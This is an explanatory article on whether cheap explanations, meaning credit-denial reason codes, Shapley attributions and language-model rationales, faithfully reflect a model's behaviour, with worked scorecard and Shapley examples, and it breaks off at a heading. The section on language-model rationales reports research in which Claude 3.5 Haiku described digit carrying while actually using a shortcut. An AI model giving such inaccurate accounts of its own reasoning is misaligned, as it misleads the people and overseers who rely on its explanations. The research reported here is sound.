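# Do cheap templated explanations stay faithful to what a model actually did?

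## What is a cheap explanation, and what would make it faithful?

An explanation of an automated decision is a statement, in words or numbers, of why a computer model gave a particular output for a particular case. A familiar example is the letter a lender sends after refusing a loan. US law requires the lender to give its main reasons, either in that letter or on request, and if a statistical model made the decision, the lender has to derive those reasons from the model.

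Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022) work through one such refusal with simulated data in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They built a model that predicts the probability of default from ten facts about a credit card applicant, such as balances, overdue accounts and the age of the first credit account. Their imaginary lender declines anyone above 0.25, and one applicant scores 0.294. To find out why, they compare the applicant with a reference profile, a hypothetical low-risk borrower who scores 0.016. The applicant has a much shorter credit history, and lenders have requested the applicant's credit record three times in the past year, compared with none for the reference. They attribute 59.5% of the gap between the two scores to the short history and 31.2% to the recent requests.

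The applicant would see none of these figures. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes sample letters in its *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The one for scored applications contains the sentence "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were", followed by a few stock phrases. Two of them, "Insufficient credit experience" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", roughly fit this case. The first is a little loose, since the model counted the months since the applicant's first account, which is only part of what "experience" suggests. The letter would also leave out the reference profile and the other eight inputs.

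### What the cheap versions save

The letter is a template with fixed wording and slots that a program fills from the model's inputs or from calculations about them. Lenders usually fill the slots with reason codes, which are stock phrases that each correspond to one or more inputs. The CFPB's checklist form has 23 such phrases and a blank line for anything else. With a template, nobody has to draft a letter for each applicant, the lender's lawyers can review every possible sentence in advance, and the applicant has only a few phrases to read. The lender still has to work out which phrases apply.

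That work needs an attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input contributed to one output, like the 59.5% and 31.2% above. Exact attributions can require very many runs of the model, so developers often estimate them. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, runs the model on only a sample of the input combinations. An amortised explainer is a second model, trained once, that outputs the attributions for any new case in a single pass. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found on three datasets that KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the original model per explanation to match the accuracy of their amortised explainer.

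Developers can also store an attribution and reuse it. *CANDLE* (2025), a system for diagnosing age-related muscle loss, keeps a library of past attributions so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each patient. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, reused attributions for a stream of simulated data centre readings, where a model scores each new reading for signs of a fault. Their program computed a new attribution on about 8% of steps for temperature and 5% for power, and showed the most recent one on the remaining steps. In a timing test, the average explanation delay fell from 62.59 to 9.75 milliseconds per decision. The researchers label a reused attribution as context from an earlier event, because it can become outdated when a fault develops slowly or a new sensor starts to matter.

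Language models offer a third way to economize, the rationale, which is a short explanation that the model itself writes for an answer. It needs no separate calculation, takes only the computing time for a sentence or two, and is quick to read.

### Faithful and plausible

A cheap explanation may or may not be right, because cheapness describes only how it was produced. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Earlier research had often conflated the two. "Reasoning" is a loose word for what a credit scoring formula does, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, instead refer to the model's behaviour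 for a particular input. On either wording, a faithful explanation accurately represents what the output depended on in the case at hand.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that an explanation can have one of the two qualities without the other. It highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would do better at their task, because they would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. But by design, the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. The system would still score well in a study that measured only how well people performed.

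An explanation can also be faithful but not very plausible. The CFPB's official commentary on the lending rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives "age of automobile" as a reason that a lender must disclose if the model used it, even if an applicant would struggle to see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. By contrast, "insufficient credit experience" would sound sensible on nearly any refusal, whether or not the model gave it any weight. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

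An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful does more harm than one that looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasons. In lending, if a mistaken entry in the lender's records caused a rejection but the notice lists other reasons, the applicant has no cause to check the entry.

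A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that drops information, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The CFPB takes a similar position in its commentary on credit notices. It considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But lenders may not leave out a principal reason or list a factor that the model did not score.

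The difficult cases are explanations that omit something that mattered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that a language model's explanation need not describe every internal computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats verbal explanations as compressed summaries that shouldn't be expected to list every influence, and warns that a test can mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. Both positions allow an explanation to omit small influences, but they disagree about omitting a large one. In that case the stricter view seems right for most uses, because a reader who gets three minor reasons will take them for the major ones.

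### Dividing a score among its inputs

For some models, a faithful attribution takes almost no computation. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's contribution is exactly its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference profile's value. Faithful attribution is harder when inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

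In a model with two factors, A and B, switching A alone from its reference value to the applicant's value might add 1 to the risk score, and switching B alone might add 2. If switching both adds 5, that is 2 more than the separate effects combined, so we need a rule for dividing the extra 2 between the factors. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised such a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. His rule, the Shapley value, averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be switched.

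| Order of switching | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 1 | 4 |
| B first, then A | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

A receives 2 and B receives 3, and the two sum to the full change of 5. For any number of inputs *d*, write *v*(*S*) for the model's score when the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference profile's values. The Shapley value of input *i* is then

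$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs. The square bracket holds the change in score from switching input *i* after the inputs in *S* have already switched. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. Other versions of the method define *v* differently, for instance by averaging over many people instead of using one reference profile, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that this choice has a substantial effect on the attributions that come out.

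A's value of 2 is a fair division of a joint effect, and no single change to the application corresponds to it. In the example, switching only A adds 1 to the score, and switching it back when B is also present removes 3.

The formula also shows why exact calculation can take so much computation. Two factors require the model's score for four combinations: neither factor, A alone, B alone, and both. Three factors require eight, and *d* inputs require up to 2^*d*. The ten inputs in the Wells Fargo example require 1,024 runs of the model, which is easily manageable. Nair and colleagues consider the exact calculation practical up to about twenty inputs, or roughly a million runs for each applicant. But one of the datasets that Jethani and colleagues used describes companies by 96 inputs, and 2^96 is about 8 followed by 28 zeros. A model with a simple structure can avoid much of this computation.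 If inputs interact only in pairs, ten of them require at most 180 evaluations of the small two-input pieces. No general shortcut is known for arbitrary models, which is why estimates are needed.

### From decision to sentence

A lender that starts from a refusal and ends with a printed reason goes through five steps. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which a US nonprofit drew up with a group of large banks, describes a common version:

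1. Choose a comparison, meaning the reference profile or group of applicants against which to measure this one.
2. Compute how much each input contributed to the difference in score.
3. Group similar inputs under one reason and add up their contributions.
4. Keep the four or five largest reasons.
5. Put each into words, usually a stock phrase.

The order of the middle steps varies. Nair and colleagues first compute a contribution for each of the ten inputs, then group the closely related ones and compute again, treating each group as a single input instead of adding up its members' contributions. A lender that picked the top few inputs before grouping them could find that they all belonged to the same group, which would leave only one reason to print.

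Each step can introduce an error, and accuracy at one step does not make up for a mistake at another. What the explanation covers depends on the reference profile chosen for comparison. In the opening case, the applicant narrowly missed the cut-off, at 0.294 against 0.25, while the reference profile was at 0.016. On the paper's log-odds scale, a rescaling of probability, only about 7% of the gap between the applicant and the reference lies between the applicant and the cut-off. The attribution therefore mostly explains why the applicant is not an exceptionally safe borrower, rather than why the lender refused the loan. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cut-off, and their argument is hard to dispute when the explanation is for a notice of refusal.

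An estimate may miss the exact value at the second step. Even exact Shapley values can rank reasons in an order that misleads the applicant. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5 independently. The Shapley rule splits the 4 evenly, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons will list missed payments and inquiries. But an applicant who fixed just one of the two interacting factors would cut the score by 4, while fixing the missed payments would cut it by only 3 and fixing the inquiries by 2.5.

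Grouping inputs can also change their measured contribution. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the Shapley value of a group does not in general equal the sum of its members' values. In the Wells Fargo example, the difference is tiny for the two inquiry counts (1.196 added up, 1.173 as a group). For a second applicant in the same paper, the two measures of debt come to −0.173 added up and −0.328 as a group. The paper also cautions that a large group contribution does not show which member to put on the notice, since a group of inputs about revolving credit could score badly because of a high balance or a low limit.

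Selection can then leave out a reason that was nearly as large as the last one kept. The CFPB also warns lenders against just ticking the box on the form that comes closest to the real reason. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

### When a language model writes the reason

An auditor can repeat all five steps. Anyone with access to the credit model, the reference profile, the grouping and the list of phrases can trace the printed reason back to the inputs. A language model's rationale can't be traced this way, because the model generates it as text and no rule ties its words to the computation that produced the answer. When the rationale comes after the answer, the answer cannot have depended on it.

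Jacovi and Goldberg raised the problem in 2020 for systems that used a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. This training teaches the generator to produce text that resembles a human explanation, which makes it plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. Having one model write both the answer and the explanation doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, even if the model writes its reasoning first (chain of thought). The written steps can then influence the answer, but *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how information can still pass from the prompt to the answer without going through them.

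Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with a component that responded to adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other components worked on the addition itself. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right, and the method it described works. Barez and colleagues class such cases as lossy rather than false, because the written account leaves out a shortcut. That reading is generous, since carrying digits is a specific procedure, and someone who used the description to predict the model's mistakes could easily look in the wrong place.

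## How are the reasons on a credit denial notice chosen?

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop US lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. As Shanklin and colleagues recount, legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. They also wanted refused applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their credit standing or correct a mistake in their records. Neither aim is met if the reasons are untrue, for example if a lender turns someone away because of race but cites a short credit history.

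### What the lender has to state

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's stated reasons to be specific and to indicate the main grounds for the refusal. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), a lender can't say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's commentary adds that the reasons must be accurate and omit no principal factor, but they can be brief. A notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently.

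Many refusals involve more than a score. If a lender scores an application and an employee then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was inconclusive and the employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, but the CFPB doesn't accept that list as a substitute for the reasons for the refusal.

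These duties have remained in force through several recent changes in federal policy. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that they owed accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm made the decision. It withdrew the circulars in 2025 along with other guidance, though Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official commentary still apply. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, kept the duty to send notices but removed the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking policy because it fell disproportionately on a protected group. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21, 2026 as the rule's effective date. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and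 a Massachusetts community development association sued in October over the changes.

The advocacy group Better Markets says the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons in its AI guidance for banks (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

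*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data an AI system used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's newly adopted rules also cover those two activities. A full list of data would help an applicant spot a wrong entry that a notice with four reasons might never mention, but it wouldn't show which entries affected the decision.

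Massachusetts has taken action over inaccurate reasons. Its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest on July 10, 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the notices allegedly went wrong. Earnest's scoring models used facts about education, such as the rank of an applicant's school and the loan default rate among its students. Employees who refused an application picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, but some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the models used. If the true reason was missing, the employees chose another. Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee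 with no insight into the scoring model had to work out why it had refused the application.

Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement also covers alleged discrimination, so the payment does not measure what inaccurate notices alone might cost a lender. The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable credit models, and to be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice.

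In the EU, the duty to explain comes mainly from data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to the customer's data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, also provides a right (Article 86) to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision. The Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

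### Three comparisons on one scorecard

Neither US nor EU law prescribes a formula for ranking the factors in a score. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these. Nair and colleagues say it is common practice to compare the applicant's value for each factor with the best or nearly the best possible value instead.

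The choice of reasons is easiest to see on a points scorecard, a simple model that adds up points for each factor. In the invented example below, the applicant has 165 points and needs 200 to pass. The figures in brackets show how far the applicant falls below each benchmark.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 73 (3) | 95 (25) | 110 (40) |
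| Credit use | 50 | 72 (22) | 66 (16) | 85 (35) |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 24 (4) | 34 (14) | 80 (60) |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 33 (8) | 30 (5) | 40 (15) |
| Total | 165 | 202 (37) | 225 (60) | 315 (150) |

If the notice has room for two reasons, each method produces a different pair. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed gives credit use and recent inquiries. Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives payment history and credit use, and comparing against the maximum gives length of credit history and payment history.

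All three calculations are correct and take very little computation. A lender can compute the averages once, when it develops the scorecard, and then needs only four subtractions per applicant. The notices differ because the benchmarks differ. In this example, people who just pass tend to have late payments too, but make up for them by using little of their available credit. Payment history therefore barely separates the applicant from them, even though it is the applicant's biggest difference from the average person.

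The comparison with the maximum is the hardest to defend. This scorecard gives up to 80 points for a very long credit history, but the average applicant earns only 34. Even the average applicant who just passed falls 56 points short of the maximum, a larger gap than on any other factor. A lender using this method would list length of credit history on many notices, mostly because of how it designed the scorecard. It would also struggle to show that its results are substantially similar to those of the CFPB's two methods.

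Of those two, the comparison with people who just passed comes closer to explaining why the lender refused this applicant. But it leaves payment history off the notice, even though the applicant needed 35 more points and a perfect payment record would have added 40. It does list recent inquiries, which could have added at most 15 points, so an applicant who took the notice as advice and worked only on inquiries would still fail.

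### Baseline Shapley

Subtraction is enough on a scorecard because the factors don't interact. When factors do interact, Nair and colleagues compute Shapley values against a single reference profile that the lender would approve. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed this version, called baseline Shapley, in 2020 for explaining models in general, and Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure for credit notices. Nair and colleagues prefer to measure scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.

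The reference profile affects both the size of the gap in scores and the way baseline Shapley divides it. Suppose that part of the risk score equals 2 times the number of late payments times the share of available credit in use. Baseline Shapley then assigns late payments 2 times the difference in late payments times the average of the applicant's and the reference's credit use. It assigns credit use 2 times the difference in credit use times the average of their late payments. Take an applicant with two late payments who uses 90% of the available credit. Against a reference with no late payments and 10% use, late payments contribute 2.0 and credit use 1.6. Against a reference with one late payment and 30% use, late payments contribute 1.2 and credit use 1.8, so the order of the reasons reverses even though the applicant and the model are the same.

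Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference profile, but they consider a percentile of each factor, such as the median, more reasonable than the maximum. For the applicant, the best reference would be the nearest profile the model would have approved, since that shows the smallest sufficient change. But the lender estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so its exact position is uncertain. The reference would also differ between applicants, which could be hard to explain to customers. And it might require a change that the applicant can't make, so the lender might restrict the search to factors that are easier to change.

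In their illustration, they use the 75th percentile of each factor as the reference profile. They set the ten values separately, so the profile may not resemble any real borrower. The choice of reference matters most for applicants who nearly passed, such as their first refused applicant, for whom this profile was a poor match. Their second applicant has a predicted default probability of 0.858, far above the cut-off of 0.25, and about half of the log-odds gap between this applicant and the profile lies above the cut-off. The largest contributions come from accounts overdue in the past year (31.3%), the amount overdue (28.9%) and a short credit history (26.5%). Any sensible comparison would probably keep overdue debt on this applicant's notice.

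Baseline Shapley also requires the lender to score mixtures of the applicant and the reference, because it averages over every order of switching. These mixtures may describe people who don't exist. One mixture for the second applicant would have no overdue accounts but a large overdue amount. Nair and colleagues warn that a model can be unreliable on combinations outside its training data, and they recommend switching closely related factors together.

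Nair and colleagues also place conditions on the credit model. If lenders expect risk to rise with the number of overdue accounts, the model's score should never fall as that number increases. Otherwise the explanations may make no sense to anyone. The score should also change smoothly. Models built from decision trees sort applicants into groups and give everyone in a group the same value, so two almost identical people can land in different groups and receive clearly different scores. Nair and colleagues argue that no lender could reasonably explain such a difference to an applicant. Their objection is strongest for a single tree, and they acknowledge that the jumps may be small in models that combine many trees, which lenders often use.

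### One applicant, two comparison groups

A lender can compare the applicant with a group of real borrowers instead of a single invented profile. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* tests two ways of choosing that group. The researchers simulated credit records, trained a model that combines many decision trees, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. For each refusal, they took 50 people whose estimated risk was at or just below the cut-off and averaged the baseline Shapley values over the 50 comparisons. With six groups of factors, each comparison takes 64 model evaluations, so explaining one refusal takes 3,200.

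One method picked the 50 people at random from those who just passed, while the other picked those most similar to the applicant, meaning the people the model's trees most often sorted into the same boxes. The researchers describe one refused applicant who had an account at least 90 days overdue, had last missed a payment a month earlier, and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit.

| | Random group | Similar group |
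|---|---|---|
| Share with an account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log-odds, including smaller factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random group, late payments explain more than the entire gap, and small favourable factors offset the excess. Revolving credit, which covers credit card balances and limits, slightly favours the applicant because the random group uses just as much of its credit. When the applicant is compared with the similar group, late payments count for less because everyone in that group has them too. Revolving credit becomes the leading reason because the similar group uses only about half as much of its limit as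 the applicant does. As on the scorecard, a fault the applicant shares with the comparison group largely disappears from the explanation.

The researchers chose this case because the shift was unusually large, but smaller shifts were common. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. In 11% of cases it changed from late payments to revolving credit, and in 5% it changed the other way. Errors in the credit model mattered much less in this simulation. The researchers had written the simulation, so they knew the true formula for risk and could substitute it for the trained model. When they did so with the same comparison groups, the leading reason changed for only 6.8% of applicants.

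The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet its age counted against the applicant in the comparison with the random group. The researchers had built the simulation so that, among people who use a lot of their credit, newer files carry less risk. They stress that this is not evidence about real lending. A lender with such a model could still truthfully give "length of credit history" as the second reason. Because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, nearly every reader would conclude that 24 years was too short.

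Both groups consist of people who just passed, so a lender could present either as a version of the CFPB's first method. The random group fits the wording better, because the commentary refers to the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, not only those who resemble the person refused. The commentary sets no threshold for "substantially similar", but the phrase is hard to apply to a method that changes the leading reason for about a third of applicants.

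### When factors act together

After settling on a reference profile, a lender must still decide how to treat effects that two factors produce jointly. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Ranking factors by Shapley value then gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of correcting one factor at a time.

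| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A two-reason notice based on Shapley values lists only missed payments and inquiries. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this gives an applicant no reason to check their credit use, even if the lender's record of it is wrong.

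One argument for the Shapley ranking is that it avoids double counting. The joint effect is only 4 points, and counting it in full for both factors would credit them with 8. Dividing it between them makes sense if the "principal reasons" are the factors that account for the largest shares of the difference in score, but Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules that requires this reading. A notice doesn't state shares, and one purpose of the law is to direct applicants to the changes and errors that matter most.

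Shanklin and colleagues also describe how ranking by single corrections can fail. Suppose a lender adds a 4-point penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor appears to have no effect. This ranking would list neither factor, although together they added more than missed payments did. The Shapley value would give each factor 2 points.

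Neither ranking reliably identifies the best pair of changes. In the first example, improving the two factors on the Shapley notice lowers the score by 5.5. Improving the two factors with the largest single effects lowers it by only 4, because the second improvement adds nothing once the first has removed the joint effect. The best pair, lower credit use and no missed payments, takes one factor from each list and would lower the score by 7. To give useful advice, a lender would have to compare combinations of changes rather than rank individual factors.

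The numbers in these examples are invented, and lenders' models may contain few interactions this strong. Nair and colleagues found noticeable interactions between only two pairs of factors in their simulated model. The factors in each pair measured nearly the same thing, either debt or use of available credit, so a lender would probably combine them anyway. The problem would be more serious if unrelated factors interacted, which a lender can test for before choosing a method.

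In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result. That is closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the Shapley value, so a lender operating under both legal systems could give two accurate explanations of the same score that emphasise different factors.

A counterfactual explanation tells people which changes would have produced a different decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations, like lists of principal reasons, highlight a few factors, withhold the rest, and are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that the lender can put different factors on a common scale just by looking at its data.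 On the scorecard above, 20 points of credit use and 20 points of credit history count equally, but an applicant might gain the first by paying off a card and the second only by waiting for years.

They also question the assumption that each factor affects only the credit decision. Someone who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for time with the current employer, and a change that improves an application may be bad for the person's life in other ways. The advice also assumes that the model stays the same. An applicant who spends a year reducing a balance may find that the lender's new model gives balances less weight.

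Barocas and his co-authors are especially concerned about the power this gives lenders to decide which factors to highlight. Applied to the scorecard, both of the CFPB's approved methods list credit use, but one adds recent inquiries and the other adds payment history. A lender could choose the method whose reasons are less likely to provoke complaints, and every notice would still list factors the lender had actually scored. The applicant could not detect this from the letter, because the lender doesn't have to say which comparison it used.

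## What is lost when reasons are grouped and put into stock wording?

A machine-learning credit model can have hundreds of inputs, but a notice has room for only four or five reasons. Before using such a model, a lender draws up a table that assigns the inputs to reason codes. In FinRegLab's framework, many inputs can share a reason, but each input belongs to only one, with very rare exceptions. The framework suggests starting from how the developers built the inputs, because many are variants of one another, such as an applicant's average, highest and lowest card balance. Some lenders also look for strongly correlated inputs, but only to start a discussion, since two inputs can rise and fall together without meaning the same thing.

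FinRegLab shows why this matters with an invented applicant, whose eight largest Shapley values are these:

| Input | Applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 |
| Late payments on retail cards, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 |
| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 |
| Late payments on retail cards, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 |
| Share of revolving credit in use today | 101% | 0.10 |
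| Average share in use, last 6 months | 99% | 0.10 |
| Total unsecured credit outstanding | $124,058 | 0.10 |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 1 | 0.10 |

FinRegLab adds up the values under each reason. Late card payments become one reason worth 0.7, which leaves room in the notice for credit utilisation (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and bankruptcy (0.1). If a program simply picked the four largest values, all four would be about late card payments, and the applicant would learn nothing about the other three problems.

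The developers measured late card payments in four ways and bankruptcy in only one, and grouping corrects for this arbitrary difference. Grouping can also include a reason that would otherwise be left out. If ten inputs about savings each added 0.05, none of them would make this applicant's top four, although together they would add 0.5.

The result depends on how the lender groups the reasons. If it kept the 30-day and 90-day counts separate, this applicant's notice would start with two reasons about late payments, worth 0.4 and 0.3, followed by utilisation at 0.2. Balances and bankruptcy would tie for the last place, and the notice would omit one of them.

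Adding up the contributions in a group can also hide a factor that hurt an applicant, because positive and negative contributions can offset each other. Suppose recent late payments add 0.3 to the applicant's risk and a clean record in earlier years subtracts 0.25. The combined "payment history" reason totals only 0.05 and will probably not be listed, even though the late payments counted against the applicant more than most of the reasons that are listed.

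A short list of ungrouped reasons can leave out a lot. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model with 17 inputs on public loan records. On average, an applicant's four largest attributions made up 72.3% of the total, ignoring signs, so a list of four inputs would omit more than a quarter of what moved the score.

### Is it valid to add up Shapley values?

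FinRegLab considers it valid to add up the Shapley values in a group because they "can be summed and retain their meaning". This is true of the total, since the reasons still add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the reference score no matter how the lender groups the inputs. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a group's sum generally differs from the Shapley value the group would have if it were treated as a single factor.

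Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, add 6 to the risk score when all three have the applicant's values and nothing otherwise. Whichever input is switched to the applicant's value last adds the full 6. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2. If A and B belong to the same reason, their values sum to 4. But if the lender switches A and B together as one factor, the pair is last in half the possible orders and receives 3.

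| Method | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the separate values | 4 | 2 |
| Treat A and B as one factor | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the applicant has another problem, D, which adds 3.5 regardless of the others. The notice starts with A and B under the first method and with D under the second.

The two methods can differ only when three or more inputs interact and the lender groups at least two of them, but not all, under one reason. When inputs interact only in pairs, the Shapley rule splits each joint effect evenly between the two inputs. If both inputs belong to the same reason, that reason gets the whole effect, and if they belong to different reasons, each reason gets half. Treating the groups as single factors gives the same result. FinRegLab's claim is therefore exactly right for models whose inputs interact at most in pairs, but less reliable for models built from deep decision trees, where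 a single branch can depend on six or eight inputs.

Sums have some advantages over group values. With group values, C rises from 2 to 3 in the example when the lender merges A and B, although nothing about C has changed. A lender could therefore move one reason up the list by merging others, which it can't do with sums. Sums are also convenient because fast software for tree models produces a value for each input.

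Still, the group value seems the better match for a notice that presents the group as one reason. It also avoids many of the impossible mixtures that Nair and colleagues warn about, such as an applicant with two late payments in the last 30 days and none in the last 90. Exact group values also take less computation, because four groups have only 16 combinations, while eight separate inputs have 256.

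A lender that also wants values for individual inputs can calculate the group values first and then divide each one among the group's members. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses this two-stage method to trace unfairness between groups of people to particular inputs, and credits it to economists who developed it to study income inequality. FinRegLab reports that some lenders have begun using a similar method, the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep each group together. In the example, A and B would receive 1.5 each and C would receive 3.

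With other measures of importance, adding up the scores of individual inputs can badly misstate their combined importance. *FORTE* (2026), a framework for retiring inputs from commercial recommendation systems, measured how much a model's ranking accuracy fell when engineers scrambled its inputs. The losses from scrambling them one at a time added up to 6.55%, but scrambling all of them together lowered accuracy by only about 3.08%. A lender that added up such figures could greatly overstate a reason's importance just because it covered many inputs.

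### The wrong direction

Even when the right group is listed first, the wording can reverse its meaning. FinRegLab notes that credit models often assign the lowest risk to people who use a moderate share of their available credit. Very low use, like high use, raises the estimated risk. If a model marked an applicant down for low use, the explanation "credit usage too high" is false. An applicant who took it as advice would use even less credit and might score worse next time.

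A lender can leave out the direction, but most readers would still take "credit usage" to mean that they had used too much. The lender can also constrain the model so that more credit use never lowers the predicted risk, but this loses some accuracy if the U-shaped pattern is real.

Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes a third approach. The company, which uses machine learning in credit decisions, adds up attributions within predefined groups and then calculates a "D-score", which measures how well the applicant's figures fit a phrase such as "balances too high". If they fit badly, the program can choose a phrase about low balances instead.

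Comparing the applicant's figures with the phrase is a useful check but can miss some cases. Suppose a model assigns the lowest risk to people who use 30% of their credit, most applicants use 10%, and one applicant uses 20%. That applicant's usage is high compared with other people's, yet raising it to 30% would lower the predicted risk. To find the direction reliably, the lender has to change the input in the model and see whether the risk rises or falls.

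Stock wording can mislead in a similar way when information is missing. If an applicant left the question about savings blank and the model counted the blank against them, the reason "current savings and investments" suggests that the lender saw the savings and found them too small. Upstart's program changes the reason to a lack of information about savings, so the applicant knows to answer the question.

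### True but vague

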